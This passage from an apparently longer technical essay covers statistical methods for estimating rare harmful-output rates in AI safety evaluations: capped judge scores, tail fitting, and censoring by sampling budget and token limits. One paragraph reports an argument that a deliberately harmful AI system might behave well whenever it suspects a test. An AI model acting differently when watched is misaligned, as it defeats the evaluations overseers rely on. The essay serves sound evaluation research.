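*Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation* (2025) uses automated graders to fill in missing marks on written tests before a model estimates each student's ability. It leaves the uncertainty in those marks to future work. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) uses multiple imputation theory to judge how uncertain a language model's answers should be when information is missing. It treats the entropy of the answers as an approximate counterpart to B.

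*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against filling in a single value. The paper describes models trained on artificial data in which some numbers were exact and others were known only to lie in a range or beyond a limit. When 10%, 20% or 50% of the numbers were exact, replacing the rest with representative values gave worse predictions than discarding them, because the models learned the distribution of the replacements. A likelihood that used the ranges and limits directly gave better predictions than either method.

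### When the fitted curve is wrong

Redrawing the parameters accounts for uncertainty about which curve in the chosen family is right, but not about whether the family itself is right. If the tester imputes from an exponential tail and refits it in each file, the 95% interval for the rate above 14 is 3.8 to 6.6 per 100,000. Doing the same with a Pareto tail gives 19 to 29 per 100,000. Making more completed files would not widen either interval.

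A better variance formula doesn't solve this, because it corrects only the width of the interval and leaves the estimate unchanged. If the imputation model is wrong, an interval of the right width can still be centered on the wrong value. Yu and colleagues extended a variance method by James Robins and Naisyin Wang that remains valid when the imputation and the analysis don't match. In their simulations, the coverage of Rubin's nominal 95% intervals fell as much as 23 percentage points short in some settings and was too high in others. The alternative's coverage was generally closer to 95% in larger samples.

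Very low coverage may come more often from a biased imputation model than from the variance formula. Murray quotes Reiter as having found this, and says his own experience has been partly the same.

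## Which assumptions does the estimate rest on, and how can they be checked?

The exponential and Pareto estimates for the running example differ because they assume different curves. The choice of curve is one of five assumptions behind any estimate of the rate of scores above 14 from scores between 6 and 10.

| Assumption | Can the recorded scores test it? |
|---|---|
| Severities between 6 and 10 follow a generalized Pareto curve | Yes |
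| The same curve continues from 10 to beyond 14 | No |
| The scores are independent of one another | Yes, if the file shows which prompts are related |
| The cap is fixed, and the tester knows its value | Mostly |
| The judge orders outputs correctly near the top | No, somebody has to judge the outputs again |

The tester can't tell from the recorded scores whether the curve continues above the cap of 10. A good fit below the cap is evidence that it does only if the tester has a reason to think the same process produces both moderate and extreme outputs.

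Two fitted curves can give very different rates without either looking poor in the usual diagnostic plots. This happened with uncapped rainfall records from Maiquetía airport in Venezuela. In *Model Misspecification in Peaks Over Threshold Analysis*, Süveges and Davison (2010) left out December 1999 and fitted generalized Pareto curves above two different thresholds. The curve with the lower threshold (ξ = 0.27) put a day with 410 mm of rain at about once in 600 years, and the other (ξ = −0.03) put it at once in 30 million years. Such a day came in December 1999, during storms that killed around 30,000 people. It was almost three times as wet as any day in the previous 40 years, so both curves had to extrapolate much further beyond the data than a curve for the running example does.

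Dependence between scores mainly affects the width of the interval. Suppose the 100,000 outputs came from 4,000 templates with 25 prompts each. If the scores were independent, about 1,590 templates would have at least one output above 6. If the tester finds only 800 such templates, the scores are clustered. A correlation of 0.1 within templates multiplies the variance by 3.4 and widens the interval for the rate above 14 from 2–12 to 1–25 per 100,000. A developer with a limit of 20 per 100,000 could then no longer accept the model. A tester who wants a rate per output should keep every output and resample whole templates to get the interval. Keeping only the largest value in each cluster, as rainfall analysts often do, gives a rate per cluster instead.

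An error in the cap can greatly inflate the estimated rate. Suppose the pipeline leaves most scores exact but records every score above 9.5 as 10, which produces about 145 records at 10. A tester who enters them all as "10 or more" gets a ξ of 0.11 and estimates that scores above 14 occur at a rate of 16 per 100,000, when the true rate is 5. A histogram would expose this mistake, because it would show no scores between 9.5 and 10, where the fitted curve predicts about 45. If the cap changed partway through the evaluation, the likelihood can use a different T for each record, as long as the file includes the cap that applied to each one.

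The order of the top scores is harder to check. A judge that gives a working weapon recipe an 8 and an empty threat a 9 can still produce a smooth distribution of scores. Asking the same judge again wouldn't reveal an error it makes every time.

### Refitting with a higher threshold

If the generalized Pareto curve holds above 6, it also holds above 7 and above 8, with the same ξ. The tester can therefore refit the tail from higher thresholds and check whether the estimate stays about the same, as in a threshold-stability plot.

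In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than 40 methods for choosing the threshold. They note that these plots are hard to interpret because the estimates come from overlapping samples, and that a stable ξ doesn't guarantee that the curve fits. They recommend also checking the fit in the upper tail, for example by plotting the observed quantiles against the fitted ones. They also find that the extrapolated quantity can be steadier than ξ. In their rainfall data from Padua, ξ varied with the threshold while the estimated 100-year rainfall hardly changed. A tester should therefore plot the rate above the harm line as well as ξ.

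A cap weakens the check, because raising the threshold removes uncapped scores and keeps all the capped ones. These figures assume that the tail in the running example is exactly exponential:

| Tail threshold u | Outputs above u | Standard error of ξ | 95% interval for the rate above 14, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,000 | 0.032 | 2 to 12 |
| 7 | 946 | 0.060 | 1.5 to 17 |
| 8 | 447 | 0.13 | 0.7 to 37 |

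Without a cap, the standard error at a threshold of 8 would be 0.047. So the cap makes ξ most uncertain just below 10, where the tester most wants to know whether the curve is starting to bend.

The tail's shape may well change beyond the range used for the fit. In theory, the shape parameter ξ approaches a limit as the threshold rises, but it can do so very slowly. For normally distributed data the limit is zero, yet Belzile and Davison note that the fitted ξ is negative for all practical purposes. A curve that fits well between 6 and 10 can therefore have a slightly wrong ξ for the range from 10 to 14.

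Comparing the number of capped records with the truncated fit's prediction gives another check. The fit uses only the 1,900 scores below 10 and predicts about 51 to 185 outputs above 10, so only a large surplus or shortage at the cap would be noticeable. Even a perfect match would confirm only how many outputs reach 10, not how far above 10 they would score without the cap.

### Zhou's five checks

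Zhou applied checks like these to real language-model scores in a study of whether ξ can distinguish models that look alike by simpler measures of toxicity. Four open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing toxicity. Detoxify, a classifier, gave each completion a toxicity probability between 0 and 1.

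Before these runs, Zhou fixed five conditions for comparing two models:

1. Their average severities agree within a set tolerance.
2. The averages of their worst tenths also agree within a tolerance.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. The Anderson–Darling test, a standard test of fit, doesn't reject the generalized Pareto curve for either model.
5. For both models, ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

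A pair that met all five counted as a finding only if its ξ values differed by more than 0.10 and their confidence intervals didn't overlap.

The sample-size condition addresses a false alarm in a pilot. Zhou had added random noise to the numbers that represent the input text inside one Qwen model, and ξ appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97. But the pilot had only 2,000 prompts, which left 100 scores in the tail. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. Every curve in the pilot had passed the test of fit, so passing that test doesn't show that the sample is large enough.

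Zhou gives a formula for how many tail scores each model needs:

n ≥ 2(z_(α/2) + z_β)² (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²,

where Δξ is the difference to detect and the z values set the error rates. For a 5% significance level, 80% power and a ξ near zero, the constant is about 15.7. Detecting a difference of 0.10 then takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold, or 31,400 prompts if the tail is the top 5%. A difference of 0.05 takes four times as many.

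The formula is for uncapped scores. In the running example, 5% of the tail scores are capped, which roughly doubles the variance of the estimate of ξ, so detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 3,300 outputs above 6 from each model. Zhou's rule for a finding is also stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with a true difference of exactly 0.10, the rule detected it no more than about 46% of the time, since half of the estimated differences fall below 0.10 by chance. It reached 80% power only when the true difference was about 0.15.

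Zhou rejected another apparent finding because it failed the stability condition. In comparisons of all six pairs of models at five thresholds, only Qwen and the larger Llama model appeared to differ, and only at the 97th percentile. Their tail indices differed by 0.139 there and their intervals didn't overlap, but Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 at the neighbouring thresholds.

I think the rejection was right, but the tolerance of 0.05 is very strict. With 30,000 prompts, 900 scores lie above the 97th percentile and 300 above the 99th. Even if two models had exact generalized Pareto tails with ξ near zero, sampling error would make at least one fail about half the time. Zhou says the tolerance has no theoretical basis. The better reason for doubt is that the pair passed in only one of 30 comparisons, at a threshold where Qwen's estimate was within its usual scatter.

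None of the six pairs produced a finding. This negative result is weak, as Zhou largely admits. For the main comparison, Zhou chose the 99th percentile after seeing the data, and only one pair had averages similar enough to compare. That pair's tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the floor of 0.10. One per cent of 30,000 prompts gives only 300 tail scores, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. By Zhou's formula, 300 scores can detect only differences of about 0.23 or more, so a real difference of 0.15 could easily have been missed.

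The study covers one dataset and four models, and the protocol has not yet confirmed a difference in real data. Zhou also warns that an analyst could misuse the same sequence of steps (find a problem, change the scale, choose a new threshold) to produce a positive result.

### The tail index depends on the scale

Zhou first fitted Detoxify's untransformed probabilities. With the top 5% as the tail, ξ was between 0.9 and 1.2 for the four models, which would mean extremely heavy tails, and the Anderson–Darling test rejected three of the four fits. Zhou then converted each probability s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which undoes the logistic function and has no upper limit. On that scale, with the top 1% as the tail, ξ was between −0.18 and 0, and the test rejected none of the fits.

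I don't think the upper limit of 1 can fully explain the heavy tails, although Zhou attributes them to it, because a limit pushes ξ down. It explains why Mistral-Nemo had a ξ of −1.01 in the top 1% of its probabilities, where many scores were crowded just below 1. The high ξ values in the top 5% probably come from the logistic function. For small probabilities, this function is almost the same as e^ℓ, where ℓ is the classifier's internal score. If ℓ has an exponential tail (ξ = 0) with a mean excess of 1, then e^ℓ has a Pareto tail with ξ = 1, so the same completions can have a different ξ on each scale.

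Likewise, in the running example, replacing every severity S with e^S keeps the outputs in the same order but changes ξ from 0 to 1.335. The estimated rate above the harm line is still 5 per 100,000, because an exponential curve for S and a Pareto curve for e^S are the same model. Other changes of scale do change the estimate. Generalized Pareto curves matched to the same numbers of outputs with S above 8 and above 10 give 6.2 per 100,000 when fitted to S² (ξ = 0.17) and 3.4 per 100,000 when fitted to log S (ξ = −0.17).

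Ocean engineers have a practical version of this problem, because the force of waves on a platform grows with the square of their height. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for Choice of Measurement Scale in Extreme Value Modeling*, analysed the same North Sea waves both ways:

| Scale of the analysis | Tail index ξ | Wave height expected once in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Height | −0.12 | 14.7 m (13.6 to 16.4) |
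| Height squared, converted back | 0.11 | 16.3 m (14.5 to 18.9) |

The first analysis implies that wave height has an upper limit, the second implies that it has none, and their intervals for ξ don't overlap. Wadsworth and colleagues show that raising a variable to the power λ changes its ξ by about (λ − 1)σ/u, where σ is the scale of the tail and u its level. The change fades at very high levels unless the tail is heavy, but real data never reach those levels. They therefore estimate λ together with the other parameters, so that the interval includes the uncertainty about λ.

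In the running example, the range from 3.4 to 6.2 is well inside the sampling interval of 2 to 12, so the choice of scale matters less than sampling error. The choice matters more as the harm line moves further from the cap. It also matters when comparing ξ between evaluations that use different scales, because a value of ξ means little without its scale.

The logit helps only when scores near 1 are crowded together but still distinct. Zhou quotes three Mistral-Nemo completions with Detoxify scores of 0.9951, 0.9956 and 0.9978. Their logits are 5.31, 5.42 and 6.12, and a tail can be fitted to these values. But if the file keeps two decimals, all three scores are 1.00, and the logit of 1 is infinite. Replacing 1.00 with 0.9999 gives a logit of 9.2, and replacing it with 0.999999 gives 13.8, so the fitted tail would depend on an arbitrary choice. A record at the cap stays censored on any scale,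 so a rounded 1.00 should be entered as "at least 0.995", or a logit of at least 5.3.

Changing the scale doesn't correct the judge's errors either. Of those three completions, a football fan's rant has the lowest score, a murder threat in a piece of fiction has the middle one, and a quoted argument on a bus or train has the highest. A logit spreads these scores out but keeps them in the same order. It also wouldn't help with the running example's harm line. If the tester divided every severity by 10 to get a number between 0 and 1, the harm line would be 1.4, which has no logit.

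### When severe outputs have a different cause

Everything so far assumes that moderate and extreme outputs belong to one distribution, but they may not. Suppose a model's ordinary mistakes have a tail with a ξ of −0.13, which is consistent with the scores below 10. These mistakes account for only 51 of the 100 capped outputs. The other 49 come from a second mechanism, and all have severities above 14.

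| Severity | One mechanism (ξ = 0) | Two mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 1,054 | 1,040 |
| 7 to 8 | 499 | 520 |
| 8 to 9 | 236 | 240 |
| 9 to 10 | 111 | 100 |
| At the cap of 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Above 14 (not recorded) | 5 | 49 |

The tester sees only the first five rows, where random variation could easily explain the differences between the columns. A single fitted curve would still pass a test of fit and give a rate of about 5 per 100,000. If the second mechanism were real, the true rate would be about ten times higher.

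The higher the harm line, the rarer the second mechanism can be and still account for most of the harmful outputs. At a harm line of 20, the exponential curve gives a rate of 0.06 per 100,000. A second mechanism that produced one such output per 100,000 would make the true rate nearly twenty times that, and there would be a 37% chance that none of its outputs appeared among the 100,000 in the test.

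The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a reason to expect a second mechanism in some AI systems. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a system is very unlikely to take one by accident. A system that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe would therefore do so much more often than a benign one. If that is right, the rate of careless mistakes between 6 and 10 is little help in estimating the rate of deliberate harm. The Center adds that such a system might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Its harmful outputs would then be missing from the evaluation, and neither a higher cap nor a better curve would recover them.

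The Center is arguing about systems that might exist and doesn't present measurements of one. It also finds the same premise hopeful, because if deliberate harm is so much more frequent than accidental harm, even a quite inaccurate estimate can be enough to tell the two kinds of system apart.

Mixtures also occur in less dramatic data. Süveges and Davison suspect that a common type of storm produced most of the wet days in the Venezuelan rainfall data and that a rarer, heavier-tailed type produced the disaster. When Zhou rescored the toxicity completions by how improbable their words were under another language model, the generalized Pareto curve failed for every model at every threshold tested. The top scores belonged to fragments of web code, stray end markers and oddly phrased instructions, which have little in common with one another or with ordinary prose.

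In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) study forecasts that extend a straight line through a model's highest risk scores. They divide the forecast's error into random noise, the curvature of the tail, and the effect of rare kinds of input missing from the evaluation set. Curvature can push the forecast in either direction, but a missing kind of input makes it too low. When they tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven. A tail heavier than the line assumes would also make the forecast too low, so this result by itself doesn't prove that missing kinds of input contributed to the error.

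The Center proposes estimating the risk from the network's internal activity instead of its outputs, but that approach has its own untested assumptions. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fitted distributions to the internal scores of small models and extrapolated from them. One of their methods treats two parts of the internal activity as independent. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that the method only makes those parts uncorrelated, and find that it tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

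### Separate fits and sensitivity analysis

Climate scientists deal with mixtures by fitting each storm type separately. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) explains that pooling the types can bias estimates for very rare events, especially if one type causes most of the worst events while the others make up most of the data just above the threshold. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is to fit a separate tail for each category of prompt or harm.

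Counting capped outputs by category shows whether the categories need separate curves. Suppose cyber prompts produce a fifth of the outputs that score above 6. If all categories have the same tail, cyber prompts should also produce about 20 of the 100 capped outputs. If they produce 60, a single curve is wrong.

Fitting each category separately makes the estimates less precise. If the tester divides the running example into five equal categories, each has 400 outputs above 6 and 20 at the cap, and each category's rate above 14 is uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction. The categories also have to match the mechanisms. A tester can label prompts by topic, such as cyber or medical, but nobody can identify in advance which prompts will lead a model to decide to cause harm.

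Since no check can confirm that the curve continues above the cap, the tester can instead ask how much the answer depends on it. In the running example, the fitted curve has a scale of 1.335 at the cap. Suppose the tester keeps that scale but lets the tail above 10 have a different ξ from the tail below it. The rate above 14 is then

p = 0.001 × (1 + 4ξ/1.335)^(−1/ξ).

| ξ above the cap | Outputs above 14, per 100,000 |
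|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 25 |

The rate reaches 20 per 100,000 when ξ is about 0.7. A developer with a limit of 20 therefore only needs to know whether ξ could be as high as 0.7 above the cap when the scores below it suggest a value near 0. Süveges and Davison remark that ξ appears to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 in many applications. That range gives a rate of 0 to 16 per 100,000, and sampling error raises the upper end to about 23.

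A tester could then report three results, each with its assumption. The rate above 14 is 2 to 12 per 100,000 if the fitted curve continues, 0 to about 23 if ξ changes at the cap but stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0 to 122 if the tester assumes nothing about the tail. Which result a developer should act on depends on how much harm an error would do. Parulekar and Liu found that their ranking of estimation methods depended on how they penalised errors. When they penalised underestimates heavily, a method that tended to guess too high could beat a less biased one. A developer worried about a catastrophe has the same reason to act on the upper end of a range.

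A second mechanism needs its own calculation, because changing ξ doesn't account for it. Suppose a share w of the capped outputs comes from a mechanism that always produces scores above 14, and the rest follow the exponential curve. The rate is then 5 + 95w per 100,000, which passes 20 when 16 of the 100 capped outputs come from the second mechanism. The tester can't tell from the scores whether that many do, but 100 outputs are few enough to read.

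## What if the limit is on attempts or tokens rather than on the score?

The tester can read the 100 capped outputs to count how many lie above the harm line, but this won't uncover harmful outputs that the model would have produced if sampled for longer. Most evaluations sample each prompt only a few times, so the limit on sampling matters even when the judge just marks outputs as harmful or harmless, with no scale to cap.

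Let J be the number of the attempt on which a prompt first produces a harmful output, and let B be the sampling budget, the maximum number of attempts. If B is 10 and the seventh output is the first harmful one, J is 7. If all ten outputs are harmless, the tester knows only that J is greater than 10. The tester records min(J, B) and whether a harmful output appeared, just as a capped pipeline records min(S, T). The waiting time J is therefore right-censored at B, even though each score is binary.

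Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with it. Its basic quantity is the survival function, the probability that the event has not yet happened. For a prompt with elicitation probability θ and independent attempts, the survival function is

P(J > k) = (1 − θ)^k.

### Why none in ten attempts isn't a rate of zero

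Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. The chance of seeing nothing harmful in 10 attempts is 0.999^10, or about 99%. If users sent the prompt a million times, the model would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs, but a tester who had recorded a rate of zero would have predicted none. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, ten harmless outputs rule out only elicitation probabilities above 26%, at 95% confidence.

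Testing more prompts doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, and the tester samples each prompt 10 times. About 10 prompts produce a harmful output and 990 don't. The overall rate, 10 harmful outputs in 10,000 attempts, is correct. But the tester may also want to forecast how many prompts would produce at least one harmful output in 1,000 attempts. The observed rate is zero for 990 prompts and 10% for the other 10, so a forecast based on each prompt's own rate is 1% of prompts. The right answer is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

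A likelihood that treats the 990 prompts as censored avoids this error. If the tester stops sampling a prompt at its first harmful output, the estimated average waiting time is the total number of attempts divided by the number of harmful outputs. This is the same formula as for the exponential scale with capped scores, and here it gives the correct value of about 1,000 attempts.

However, the formula assumes that all prompts have the same elicitation probability, and in real prompts this probability varies widely. A tester can predict the waiting time for each prompt separately or model how the probabilities vary.

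### A lower bound on the waiting time for each prompt

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. Their time-to-unsafe-sampling is the waiting time J, and an automated classifier decides which outputs are unsafe. For a new prompt x, they calculate a lower bound L(x) that J should reach or exceed 90% of the time. If a prompt's elicitation probability is one in 1,000, the ideal bound is about 105 attempts, because the chance of a harmful output within that many attempts is 10%. The average waiting time is 1,000 attempts.

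The method first trains a model to predict quantiles of the waiting time from the prompt's text. The predicted quantile q_τ(x) is the number of attempts by which a share τ of waiting times should have ended. If the predictions were perfect, q_0.1(x) would be the 90% bound. Since they aren't, the researchers use a separate set of calibration prompts to find the τ that gives the right error rate.

Suppose a prompt's predicted quantile is 400 attempts. Checking whether the prompt stays harmless that long can take all 400, because stopping after 200 harmless attempts wouldn't show whether one of the next 200 would be harmful. Davidov and colleagues therefore flip a weighted coin to decide whether each calibration prompt gets its full target number of attempts or none. The target is a fairly high predicted quantile, such as q_0.2(x), capped at a fixed maximum M.

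The probability π of sampling a prompt affects the precision of the result, because each sampled prompt stands for 1/π prompts. The researchers choose the probabilities that minimise the average of 1/π within the total budget. These probabilities are inversely proportional to the square root of the target, up to a maximum of 1, so a prompt with four times the target has half the chance of being sampled.

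For example, suppose 100 calibration prompts have a target of 100 attempts, another 100 have a target of 400, and the tester can run only 25,000 attempts, half of what all 200 prompts would need. The best sampling probabilities are 83% for prompts with the 100-attempt target and 42% for those with the 400-attempt target. Each sampled prompt then counts as 1.2 prompts in the first group and 2.4 in the second.

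The tester now tries different values of τ. For each one, the estimated share of prompts that produce a harmful output before their bound is

(1/n) × Σ 1/πᵢ,

where n is the number of calibration prompts and the sum covers the sampled prompts whose first harmful output came before q_τ(xᵢ). If five short-target prompts and five long-target ones did so, the estimate would be (5 × 1.2 + 5 × 2.4)/200, or 9%. The method raises τ until this estimate reaches 10%, and q_τ(x) at that τ becomes the bound for new prompts.

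The resulting guarantee doesn't require the quantile predictions to be accurate, and attempts on the same prompt may depend on one another. It does require the prompts to be independent draws from the distribution that the tester cares about. It also allows for some error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the share of new prompts that reach their bound is at least 90% minus

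√[(2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ)/n],

where γ is an upper limit on the weights 1/π. With 20,000 calibration prompts, a δ of 5% and no weight above 1, the guaranteed share is about 87%. If weights can be as high as 10, it falls to about 72%.

The 90% is an average over prompts. If 5% of prompts are dangerous, the bound could be too high for all of them and still be right for 95% of prompts overall. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting the prompts with the lowest or highest bounds and assuming that the 90% still applies to them, but a tester looking for dangerous prompts would want to do this.

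In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, completed the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a completion counted as unsafe if Detoxify scored it above 0.5. The calibrated bounds covered close to 90% of test prompts at every budget, with little variation across five runs, and rose as the budget grew. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious in this experiment and missed the 90% target in another with artificial data, so calibration was necessary in both cases. A simpler calibration method, which drew each prompt's budget at random, independently of the prompt, gave invalid and unstable bounds when budgets were small.

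The experiment took about 30 million completions. Training the quantile model used about 25 million of them, 500 for each of roughly 50,000 prompts. The budget that the method optimises covers only the calibration prompts. M was always below 2,400, so no bound could exceed that. With independent attempts, a correct 90% bound of 2,400 corresponds to an elicitation probability of about one in 23,000. The method can therefore rank prompts by risk and support a limit on repeated requests, but it can't show that a prompt is safe for a million requests.

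### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

A tester who needs to go beyond the sampling budget has to assume something about how elicitation probabilities vary. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that they follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is

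θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)/Beta(α, β),

where Beta(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average elicitation probability is α/(α + β), and a smaller α puts more prompts very close to zero.

A prompt with elicitation probability θ produces nothing harmful in N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Multiplying the density by this factor changes the exponent of (1 − θ) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the average over all prompts is

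P(J > N) = Beta(α, β + N)/Beta(α, β).

The same quantity is a product of N fractions:

P(J > N) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt is harmless, given that all the earlier ones were. So after j harmless attempts, the chance that the next one is harmful is α/(α + β + j). With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, this chance starts at 1% and falls to 0.83% after 10 harmless attempts and 0.33% after 100, but it never reaches zero.

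Three sets of prompts with the same average elicitation probability of 1% show how much the variation matters. The table gives the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful output:

| Attempts per prompt | All prompts at exactly 1% | α = 1, β = 99 | α = 0.5, β = 49.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 91% | 78% |
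| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The three sets are almost the same by this measure after 10 attempts but very different after 1,000. The measure rises more slowly when prompts differ in susceptibility, because the susceptible prompts produce a harmful output early, leaving the resistant ones.

For large N, P(J > N) falls in proportion to N^(−α), so the waiting time has a Pareto-type tail with a tail index of 1/α. If α is 1 or less, the average waiting time is infinite because the most resistant prompts dominate the average.

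Feng and colleagues estimate α and β by maximum likelihood from the number of harmful outputs for each prompt. A prompt with none in n attempts contributes P(J > n), as a censored observation should. They then use α to extrapolate from the share of prompts that had already produced a harmful output after n attempts:

predicted share after N attempts = 1 − (1 − share after n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose α is 0.5 and 60% of prompts have produced a harmful output after 100 attempts, so 40% have not. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies that 40% by 0.1^0.5, or about 0.32, which leaves 13%. The forecast is therefore that 87% of prompts will have produced a harmful output after 1,000 attempts.

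To test the method, the researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts at every request. They then fitted the model to a random sample of 100 attempts per request and predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a forecast that gave each request its own observed rate. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the 12 errors in its results average 1.66.)

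An error in percentage points looks small when the true share of successful requests is close to 100%, and in half of the combinations it was above 97%. The largest error came from a combination in which 88.6% of requests succeeded and the forecast was 82.5%. The forecast share of requests that did not succeed was therefore 17.5%, when the true share was 11.4%. Two of the 12 forecasts were too high and nine were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate. Feng and colleagues noticed this tendency and left its cause to future work.

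Attacks can also change rank as the number of attempts grows. One method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. A developer who compared defences with a single attempt per request could therefore choose the wrong one.

Giving similar prompts the same probability overestimates the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is the opposite of the error caused by giving each prompt its own observed rate. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) used the text of mathematics problems to predict how often language models would solve them. With a limit of 512 tokens, a direct calculation from these predictions implied that at least one of ten attempts would be correct 90.1% of the time, but the observed share was 51.4%. Adding a Beta distribution for the remaining differences between problems, and correcting the average,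 lowered the prediction to 52.1%.

### When the Beta curve is wrong near zero

Forecasts for many attempts depend mostly on prompts with very low elicitation probabilities, and a test with few attempts provides almost no information about those prompts. A Beta distribution gives no prompt a probability of exactly zero, so it predicts that every prompt will eventually produce a harmful output. Some prompts may never do so, for instance because a filter blocks them every time.

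Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share of prompts has an elicitation probability of exactly zero. The predicted success rate then levels off below 100%. But a tester can't easily estimate that share. In the example with α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, about a quarter of prompts have an elicitation probability below one in 1,000. Suppose that these prompts are in fact impossible to break:

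| Attempts per prompt | Beta curve | Same curve, with every probability below 1 in 1,000 set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.6% | 41.8% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 75% |

After 100 attempts, the difference is about one request in a set of 159, too small to detect. After 10,000 attempts, it is 18 percentage points. The forecast will instead be too low if more prompts have small but positive probabilities than the fitted curve implies.

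Nine of the 12 combinations passed the researchers' own tests of fit, one was marginal and two failed. The researchers attribute the poor fits to borderline results or to too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. The marginal combination had the largest forecasting error, while the two that failed had errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points. Passing the test is therefore an imperfect guide to accuracy. The experiments also extrapolated only tenfold.

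They also concerned attacks that often succeed, with average success rates per attempt of 3% to 68% according to the fitted curves. If the average were one in 100,000 and α were 0.5, β would be about 50,000. The formula with (n/N)^α would then apply only when n was well above 50,000, and 100 attempts on each of 159 requests would probably produce no harmful output. For rare failures, the tester would need to sample far more or use more information about the prompts.

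A tester with a fixed number of attempts can still choose how many to make on each prompt. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 total attempts and an average success rate of 9%, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. Rarer events need more attempts per prompt, because a prompt with at most one harmful output gives little information about how prompts differ.

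### Runs that reach a token limit

A token limit censors an output partway through. If an evaluation allows 4,096 tokens and the model is still working when it reaches that limit, nobody knows what it would have done next. Many evaluations score such a run as a failure when testing capability or as harmless when testing safety, but both choices record an outcome that nobody observed.

Jiang and colleagues treat these runs as censored. They collected 278,700 answers to 2,787 mathematics problems from ten language models, with each answer limited to 4,096 tokens. The limit cut off 3.42% of the answers, but the share varied widely between models. For Qwen3.5 9B, 12,235 answers were correct, 285 were wrong and 1,350 were unfinished. Its rate of wrong answers is 2.1% if all the unfinished answers would have been correct, and 11.8% if all would have been wrong. For Qwen2.5 14B, with only 23 unfinished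 answers, the range is 21.9% to 22.1%.

Their model is a competing-risks model, which survival analysts use when an observation can end in more than one way. A patient may die of cancer or of heart disease, and an answer may end correctly or incorrectly. Each ending has a hazard, the rate at which it occurs among answers that are still unfinished. Writing h₁ for correct endings and h₂ for incorrect ones, the probability that an answer is still unfinished after t tokens is

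U(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(v) + h₂(v)] dv),

and the probability that it has ended in way k is

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ U(v) h_k(v) dv.

At every length, F₁, F₂ and U add up to 1. A finished answer of length t with ending k contributes h_k(t)U(t) to the likelihood, and an answer that reached the limit C contributes U(C), so we can include unfinished answers in the fit without guessing how they would have ended. In a safety evaluation, the two endings could be a harmful answer and a harmless one.

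The hazards in this study changed with length. Correct endings were most frequent fairly early, and their hazard then fell. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4-31B, an answer still unfinished late in the window eventually became more likely to end incorrectly than correctly at any given moment, so we can't assume that unfinished answers have the same accuracy as finished ones. Allowing the hazards to change with length reduced the prediction error on new problems by a modest 3.0%, measured by a score that averages squared errors over all token limits. Jiang and colleagues make no predictions beyond 4,096 tokens.

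Censoring is especially useful when runs have different limits. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 runs of an AI agent and randomly assigns each a limit of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. By 2,000 tokens, 20 runs have ended in a harmful action, 780 have ended harmlessly and 200 are unfinished. The lower limit stops 100 of those 200. The other 100 continue, and 10 end harmfully and 90 harmlessly before 8,000 tokens.

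The continuing runs show that a run still going at 2,000 tokens has a 10% chance of ending harmfully. The estimated share of harmful runs by 8,000 tokens is therefore 2% + 20% × 10%, or 4%. Counting the 100 stopped runs as harmless would give 3%, and deleting them would give 3.3%.

### When the stopping rule depends on the run

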